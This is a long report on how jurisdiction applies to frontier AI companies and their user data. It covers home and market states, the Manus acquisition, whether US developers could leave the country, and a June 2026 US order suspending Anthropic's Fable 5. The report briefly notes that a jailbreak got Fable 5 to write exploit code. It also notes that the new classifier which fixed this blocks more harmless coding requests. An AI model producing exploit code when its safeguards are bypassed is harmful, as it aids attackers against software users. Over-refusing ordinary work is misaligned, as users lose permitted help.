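# The location of frontier AI companies and user data in global governance

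## Jurisdiction, home states and market states

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer in the world, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restriction some weeks later, as Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

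A handful of firms, nearly all in the United States or China, make the most capable AI systems, and people in almost every country use them. Few governments can command these firms, because that power depends on where a firm is based. Where a firm keeps its users' data, and who controls that data, affects which governments can read it and which laws protect it.

### Frontier developers and remote use

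A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Laws need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the transparency of large AI developers, bases its definition on computation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

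The computing threshold lets a company work out in advance whether the law covers it, but the threshold doesn't rise as frontier models grow. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations only in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), so the threshold was close to the frontier when California set it and will cover more ordinary models as computing grows. To account for this, SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

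The US federal government uses capability to decide which frontier models to cover. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their capabilities in cyber operations. These tests can keep pace with the technology, but outsiders cannot check the results.

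Most people use frontier models without having a copy of them. They send requests through an app, a web page or their own software, which connects through an application programming interface (API). The model processes these requests in a data centre run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can therefore withdraw the service from everyone at once, and users' words end up on somebody else's computer. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own hardware. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Fried quotes an analysis that found at least seven developers there with formidable systems.

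### The power to make rules, to judge and to enforce

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events, and lawyers divide it into three kinds. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the definitions in the Restatement (Fourth), an influential 2018 summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, especially through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. For example, a parliament exercises jurisdiction to prescribe when it passes a privacy law covering foreign chatbots, a court exercises jurisdiction to adjudicate when it fines a chatbot's operator under that law, and a bailiff exercises jurisdiction to enforce when seizing the money from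 the operator's bank account.

Some lawyers recognise only two kinds of jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, by a group of European and Chinese experts (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), leaves out adjudication on the ground that a court is always either developing rules or applying them, so its work falls under one of the other two kinds. The threefold division is more useful for AI companies, because a foreign court may fine a developer without the fine ever being collected. The limits on each kind may also differ. The Restatement (Fourth) holds that customary international law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding, does not restrict adjudication at all, while Ryngaert thinks that it at least potentially does.

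### Grounds for claiming jurisdiction

A state that wants to make rules for conduct beyond its borders has to show some link to that conduct. Four links matter here.

Territory is the simplest ground for jurisdiction. A tourist who speeds in Japan is subject to Japanese traffic law, whatever her nationality. The territorial ground also covers acts that cross a border. If a man in one country shoots someone in another, the first country can claim jurisdiction because the act began there, and the second because it ended there. Cloud computing weakens claims based on where an act began, because a provider can split one processing job among servers in several countries or move it to wherever the law is mildest. Van Benthem and colleagues see states relying more on where the result appears. They cite the European Union's data protection law as an example and, more tentatively, China's.

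Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own people wherever they are. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens on what they earn while living abroad. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law, applies the same principle to corporations, ships and aircraft. A government can use it to regulate what a developer from its country does abroad.

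The third ground is effects felt at home. Under the Restatement, as quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a state may make law for conduct "that has a substantial effect within its territory". The standard example is a cartel of foreign companies that secretly agree on a price that shoppers at home then pay. Ryngaert cites a 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurance companies for harm to American insurers, although British law already regulated those companies. This ground is both convenient and contested because none of the conduct has to take place inside the state that claims jurisdiction. Nobody has settled how large an effect must be, and van Benthem and colleagues write that online "everything can be argued to affect almost everything else". A chatbot with ten million users in a country plainly has effects there, but the case is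 much weaker for one that only a few residents happen to have found.

The last of the four grounds is security, under which a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad against its safety or a few other basic interests. H2O's *Protective Principle* lists espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency among these acts. European states may, for example, prosecute someone who prints false euros outside Europe. Two further grounds, the nationality of the victim and the universal condemnation of crimes such as piracy, have little bearing on AI companies.

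Under the Restatement (Fourth), all of these require a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Ryngaert argues that the phrase is too vague to settle hard cases, and asks whether a payment between two foreigners connects them to the United States merely because the dollars pass through an American bank account. The same question arises when a request to an AI model passes through a server in Ireland on its way elsewhere.

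Several states can have good grounds for jurisdiction at once, and no firm rule requires one of them to yield. The previous Restatement, of 1987, held that international law forbids unreasonable claims of jurisdiction even where a ground exists. Its successor treats reasonableness only as a guide to interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert had hoped that courts would turn the older view into law, but he found only two decisions that supported it, one German and one American. The European Union's highest court declined in 1988 to weigh other states' interests in this way. Ryngaert still thinks general principles, such as proportionality and the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, call for some restraint. A developer with users in fifty countries may therefore have to obey many sets of rules, some of which may conflict.

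### Enforcement abroad and the *Lotus* judgment

The classic statement on enforcement comes from the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the court, which found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law.

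The judgment reasoned that a state may not, without a rule permitting it, "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State", but that a state acting on its own soil is broadly free to apply its laws to events abroad unless some rule forbids it. Only the first part of this reasoning still holds. Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval. Van Benthem and colleagues explain that states no longer start from complete freedom, because they name a legal basis when they extend their laws abroad and object when others overreach. Even so, *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), an article in the American Journal of International Law, finds that few international lawyers doubt that states have broad authority to legislate beyond their borders.

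By contrast, a state may almost never enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. When Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 and took him to Israel for trial, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation, as the International Law Commission recalls. Turkey did not have to act abroad to arrest Lieutenant Demons, because he had sailed into its port. A Brazilian regulator can write rules for a Californian developer and fine it for breaking them, but it cannot search the developer's offices in San Francisco or seize its servers there unless the United States agrees.

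An early internet case shows that a state can make a rule and apply it in court but be unable to enforce it abroad. In 2000 a court in Paris ordered the American company Yahoo to block users in France from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, whose display French law forbids. Enforcing the order against Yahoo's assets in California depended on American judges. Yahoo asked a federal court there for protection, and in 2001 the court declared the order unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with American free speech law. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit in 2006 without deciding whether the order was enforceable. The International Law Commission lists the dispute among cases in which national courts held that a state does not lose its claim to jurisdiction because it cannot enforce it.

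### Home states and market states

A home state has direct legal power over a frontier developer because the company, its parent or its key assets are there. A market state is one whose people use a model made by a developer based elsewhere. A country can be both. France is the home state of Mistral, a developer in Paris, and a market state for OpenAI's ChatGPT. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is also a market state for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

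A home state has all three kinds of jurisdiction over its developer: it can make the rules, try cases and enforce its decisions. A market state can usually do the first two on the basis of territory or effects. Its power to enforce depends on what the developer has within its borders, such as a sales office, a bank account or a data centre, and on the local firms the state can command, such as the networks that carry the service. If the developer has only users in the country, the government has little to seize, although it may still be able to block the service.

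Most countries are in the weaker position. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE, groups Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others as "middle powers" that face concentrated private power "largely in foreign hands". It adds that only frontier models look concentrated in a few mostly American firms and that the rest of the industry is more fragmented. It also says competition could eventually spread power more widely, though it does not treat this as guaranteed. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, were among the project's supporters.

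### Where the company is and where the data is

Home state and market state describe where the company is. The data may be somewhere else, because many providers offer data residency, a promise or a setting that keeps certain data in a chosen country or region. The table assumes a customer in the European Union, so "home" means the Union. It is based on what the companies told customers in 2025.

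| | Data at home (in the EU) | Data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Company at home (in the EU)** | Mistral's chat assistant, on its default settings | Mistral's API, when the customer picks its US endpoint |
| **Company abroad** | ChatGPT Enterprise with European data residency | DeepSeek's own chatbot, with servers in China |

A German firm that moves its staff from ordinary ChatGPT to the version with European data residency changes where their conversations are stored. But OpenAI remains an American company, so a US government order to suspend the service would still affect the firm. With Mistral's American endpoint, the developer is under French authority, but the records are stored in the United States, where American officers can physically reach them. Real arrangements are often more complicated than the four cells, since the developer may rent its servers from a cloud company with its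 own home state.

### What is at stake

Location affects four things that governments and users want. The first is regulation of the developer, which includes rules on what it may build, what it must disclose and what it owes to people its models harm. The company's location matters most here, because a developer can ignore rules that a government cannot enforce.

A government that fears a model could help someone attack a power grid wants to test it before release, when only the developer has it. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the US government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and its text in the Federal Register rules out reading this as a licensing requirement. Market states can also test models before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government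 among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

Any hospital, bank or ministry that has built its work around a foreign model also needs continued access to that model. Storing data locally does little to secure this access if the home state can order the developer to stop serving foreigners.

The fourth is user data. States want to shield their own people's conversations from foreign governments, but they also want to obtain conversations when investigating a crime. The locations of the company and its servers both matter. A state with power over the company may be able to order it to produce records stored on another continent. If a state has only the server on its territory, police can seize the disks, but these may be encrypted with keys held abroad.

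## What it means for an AI company to be based in a country

OpenAI is an American company by almost any test. Its headquarters, its managers and the largest data centre built for it are all in the United States. Other AI companies have their offices in one country, their parent in another and their suppliers in a third, and each country's government has a different kind of power over the company.

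### The parts of being based

A company is created under a state's law. The state where it is incorporated sets the rules for its internal affairs, such as what its directors owe to shareholders, and the company usually has that state's nationality under international law. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and operates from San Francisco, and it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both Delaware and California before it could restructure in 2025.

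The state where an AI company has its headquarters has access to the people who make the company's decisions and to the records of those decisions. Its courts can summon executives, and its police can search the offices. If a government has power over a controlling parent, a company that owns enough of another to appoint its directors, it can order the parent to use that control over a subsidiary in a country where the government has no authority. The subsidiary's own government may forbid the subsidiary to comply, which leaves the company with two conflicting orders.

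Governments have their most direct power over people within their territory, whom they can question, arrest or stop from leaving. They can also restrict what technology a company's employees share with each other. Under American export rules, for example, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as an export to that colleague's country.

A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, and it can stop the work done there by cutting the power or seizing the machines, though a developer with spare capacity elsewhere can move the work. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are a file that fits on a few disks. A government can seize a copy on its territory or ban its export, but a developer that serves customers from data centres in several countries keeps copies in all of them.

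Users often have a contract with a local subsidiary. OpenAI, for example, has used an Irish company for its European users since 2024. The subsidiary gives European regulators a local company they can take legal action against, but little control over the model if the engineers and the weights are in America.

A state can have power over a developer with no presence there through the developer's suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States controls exports of many chips made abroad, on the grounds that their makers depend on American technology. A government can also forbid its banks and investors to deal with a company.

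A state with power over an AI company, its parent or its managers can order the company to take actions such as handing over a model for testing. A state that controls only the chips, bank or data centre the company uses can cut off access to them, but it may have to bargain for anything else.

### Where the developers and their computers are

*The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, gives the broadest count of AI companies. It identifies 1,246 companies that produce AI, with nearly 700 in the United States, around 250 in China, 59 in the euro area, 42 in Israel and 40 in Britain. Rishabh and Shreeti started from industry labels in PitchBook, a commercial database, and used a language model to remove firms that merely use AI. They then checked the results by hand and kept only firms worth more than $500 million. Their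 count includes chip makers, cloud companies and sellers of applications, so it covers much more than frontier AI companies.

The concentration is greater when measured by models instead of companies. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The numbers come from a hand-picked list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", because a model can qualify by being heavily cited or of historical interest.

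*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, identifies the most capable models using LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. In the August 2026 version, companies in the United States and China had developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models.

The same index puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in those two countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats this figure, citing CNAS, but it comes from a June 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch's dataset at the time, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, although Epoch thought the split between countries was broadly representative.

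A newer estimate of the two countries' combined share is lower, at about 82%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. This is the better figure to use because it tracks chips through customs records and domestic production figures, and so doesn't depend on which supercomputers are publicly known. China's share is less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but its range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

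Epoch AI estimates from chip sales and company disclosures that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate counts chips by owner, not location, and American cloud companies fairly often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. They rent it from cloud companies, so the developer, the owner of the chips and the site may each fall under a different government.

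The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI has identified from satellite images and permits are all in the United States. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, and a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of its capacity. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

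### DeepMind, Mistral and Manus

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. Google bought it in 2014. Statistics mostly count it as American. Stanford HAI lists its research under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, while Britain had one. DeepMind also depends on Google for computing power. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of the computing power Google owns.

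Britain and the United States are both home states of DeepMind, but they don't have equal power over it. The British government can summon its executives, search its offices and regulate the research done in London. It can't make Google keep supplying chips or running Gemini, whereas the US government can order Google to stop doing either. Since 2022, a British law has let ministers block foreign takeovers of AI companies on security grounds, but Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014.

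Mistral is under French control but has foreign backers. Its French founders run it, and its shareholders include American venture capital funds, Nvidia, Microsoft and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines that took about 11% in 2025. These minority stakes don't let the Dutch or American government give Mistral orders, and France can veto a foreign takeover because its investment law lists AI as a sensitive technology. On these facts, France is Mistral's only home state, but the United States has a strong hold over its supplies. Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia and would struggle to train its next model if the US government stopped the sales. CNAS treats Mistral as a real alternative to American suppliers, but only for models.

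The hardest case is Manus, which sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. It is the most direct test so far of whether an AI company can change its home state, though it is not a frontier developer. Its Chinese founders built the product in Beijing and Wuhan through a company, Butterfly Effect. They moved the business to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

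China opened a security review the following month. Its concerns were transfers of data and foreign ownership of services operating in China, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In March 2026 officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement didn't name Meta. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

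The deal had apparently closed by then, and Manus's former staff were working in Meta's Singapore office, but the companies still undid it. By June early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", in a statement quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). It warned that some of them might lose their data. On 8 October Manus's parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that the company had reportedly considered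 a joint venture incorporated in China, which would open the way to a share listing in Hong Kong.

China stopped Meta's acquisition of Manus even though Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and Meta had already become its parent company. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* suggests that China could claim authority because Manus had developed its technology there. China could enforce its decision because the founders were in Beijing and Meta had business to lose, with advertisers in China bringing it more than $18 billion in revenue in 2024. Duncan Clark, a consultant quoted in the article, said the lesson for founders is that "if you start in China, you stay in China". That may be too strong, because China would have found it much harder to coerce founders who had stayed abroad and a buyer with no business in China.

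### Whether a developer could leave the United States

American developers may also want to leave one day, whether over regulation or over a quarrel with the government. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from an AI safety research group, contends that the president could stop them and probably would. The argument has five premises:

1. To escape American power, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because anything it left with an American supplier would remain under government control.
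2. The president can forbid these transfers without asking Congress.
3. A company could not make the move in secret.
4. A company that abandoned its American assets would fall behind its competitors.
5. The government would want to stop it.

Manus is good evidence that a company would have to move more than its registration and headquarters to leave a government's jurisdiction. A US developer that moved only those to Dublin, for example, would still rent its computers from Amazon or Microsoft, and the US government could order either company to cut off its access.

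The president's legal power is strongest over chips. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the executive can change on its own authority, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. The government has also used export law against a developer. Woodward and Rogoyski take the June 2026 order against Anthropic as proof of both the power and the will, although that order concerned who could use two models, not where the company could operate.

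Redwood Research's essay relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop a company from moving its money and intellectual property abroad. Under this 1977 law, the president can block transactions that involve a foreign interest after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The essay expects the loss of American control over frontier AI to qualify, but it gives no example of a president using the act to keep an American company in the country. A court has since rejected President Trump's use of the act for tariffs, which the essay sets aside because tariffs are taxes and not prohibitions. The act's exemption for "informational materials" is a harder problem. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A departing developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too, though the exemption excludes some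 export-controlled items. The president's power to block a transfer of weights under the act is therefore less certain than the essay suggests.

The essay argues that smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions in secret. This somewhat overstates the task, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one new chip counts as several of these. Smugglers also appear to have moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to China, though over several years and through many buyers. Still, nobody could empty a working data centre in Texas without the government noticing. Model weights are much easier to take. The essay relies on the threat of punishment to deter this, arguing that a powerful model with no visible training run behind it would give the thieves away and expose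 the company's leaders to arrest, but that threat is weaker once the leaders are abroad.

Redwood Research had the least data for the premise about abandoned assets, and found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is. Epoch AI's figures fill part of the gap and change the argument slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computers, so they have few chips to ship. They would have to find new providers, and their current ones, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, are all American. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. All countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18% of the total since 2022. If OpenAI left, it would need most of the computing power in those countries, which other customers are already using and American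 companies partly own. Buying new chips would require suppliers willing to defy the US government. Redwood Research makes one exception, for a company so far ahead that it could lose its computers and still lead.

The essay's claim that the government would want to stop a developer from leaving is a political prediction. In its favour, the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its 2025 action plan, and both parties in Congress have supported limits on chip sales. The Trump administration has been more relaxed about selling chips abroad, but Redwood Research replies that those sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departing developer would take its profits with it. This reply is more convincing for an announced, wholesale departure than for a slow one, in which a developer trains more of its models in foreign data centres and hires more of its researchers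 abroad. Redwood Research expects a backlash against a slow departure too, but the government has already dropped a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

An AI company is very unlikely to succeed in suddenly moving abroad against the president's wishes, so American lawmakers can discount threats to do so. According to the essay, blocking an exit is also legally easier than nationalising a company, which would need Congress's consent.

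### Choosing a lenient regulator

A company that can't move its whole business may still move a single activity to a country with lighter rules while continuing to serve customers in the stricter one. This is called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model it in *AI regulation* as a game in three steps. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market or shifts the regulated activity abroad. If too many companies shift, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to conduct beyond its borders. Companies often comply from the start, partly because they foresee that the government could extend its law.

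A company's choice depends on how hard it is to move. A business with large physical assets in the country can't easily move them, and the state can seize them. A purely digital business can serve customers from almost anywhere, as online casinos have long done. Google Books combined physical and digital operations. Google scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted its fair use defence, and showed snippets to readers in Europe, where scanning without permission might have been illegal. An AI developer can similarly train a model where copyright law is permissive and sell access elsewhere.

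Governments may also compete for such business. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The well-paid jobs that followed gave it a reason to keep its rules light, while other EU countries bore part of the harm. This is the strongest argument against the view that developers are tied to their current locations, because a company can benefit from a lenient regulator in Dublin without leaving California.

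Even so, the three scholars consider evasion "relatively rare", including among digital companies. Frontier AI may be harder to move than their model implies. They expected the chip shortage to ease and data to become the main constraint, which would have made developers more mobile, but chips are still scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that AI chip rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. The largest sites are also tied to particular power supplies in American states. Developers need heavy physical assets to train and run a model, but almost none to sell it across a border.

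It is easier for a company to threaten to leave a jurisdiction than to leave it. Lancieri and colleagues note that technology companies used fear of losing the AI race to press California's governor into vetoing a safety bill in 2024. A year later, the state enacted its transparency law, SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

OpenAI made the best-known threat against the European Union in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Withdrawing from a market requires no export licence, and the US government would have had little reason to prevent it. But OpenAI would have lost its European customers, and Altman wrote within days that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI was lobbying at the time against treating general-purpose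 models as high-risk by default. The final law of 2024 does not treat them that way, though it is unclear how much the threat contributed, and it does impose other duties on the makers of such models. OpenAI stayed, announced an office in Dublin later in 2023, and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

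## The home state's power to cut off access to a model

OpenAI could decide for itself whether to stay in Europe, but a home state can take that choice away from a developer by forbidding it to serve foreigners. The US government did this to Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could buy access to it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

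At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm which represented a customer that sued over the order.

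The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later ran the same exploit task on at least eight other models,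 including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said there had been no interagency review because the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments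 normally review applications for export licences.

The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through a cloud company lost them too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", which included customers who had chosen a European data centre.

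Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so chatbot users could switch to another model. But many businesses had connected Fable 5 to their own software, sometimes through tools that automatically choose the newest model. They had to find every such connection and work out which of their staff were foreign nationals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

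### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Foreign partners had to wait for access, including allied governments such as Britain's, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

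Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a more specific list:

- When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to it and to its safeguards.
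- Anthropic will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show the government its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will give staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it works over 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so users in every country got back a slightly more restrictive model after the company negotiated with a single government.

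The settlement is also provisional. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The legal mechanism

American export controls on commercial technology rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what companies need a licence to send abroad. BIS usually adds an item to its control list by publishing a rule. It can act faster by privately notifying a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. BIS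 has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A licence requirement works as a ban until the government grants a licence, though it is not formally one.

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, one of which was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section sets out (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

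The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This would fit an order against sales to Chinese military intelligence. But the June order applied worldwide, including to customers with no link to military intelligence, and Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

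The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which also limits what a company's employees may show their foreign colleagues. The rule treats any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the regulations.

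It is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

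The government could defend its position in at least three ways:

- **Weights.** A model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that these might include the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.
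- **Outputs.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for building a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign use might then be a reasonable precaution if the safeguards were failing. However, the letter named the two models and not any kind of output.
- **Distillation.** A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can also reverse engineer ordinary software, yet the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that computers run.

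Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown's analysis express more doubt. Their doubts carry more weight, particularly those about ordinary users, because both pieces draw on the letter's stated grounds.

One customer, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, which has employees in Canada, said that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the government's powers under the 2018 act. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

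The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later and Legion dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so the government can make the same claim again.

### Controls on new models since June

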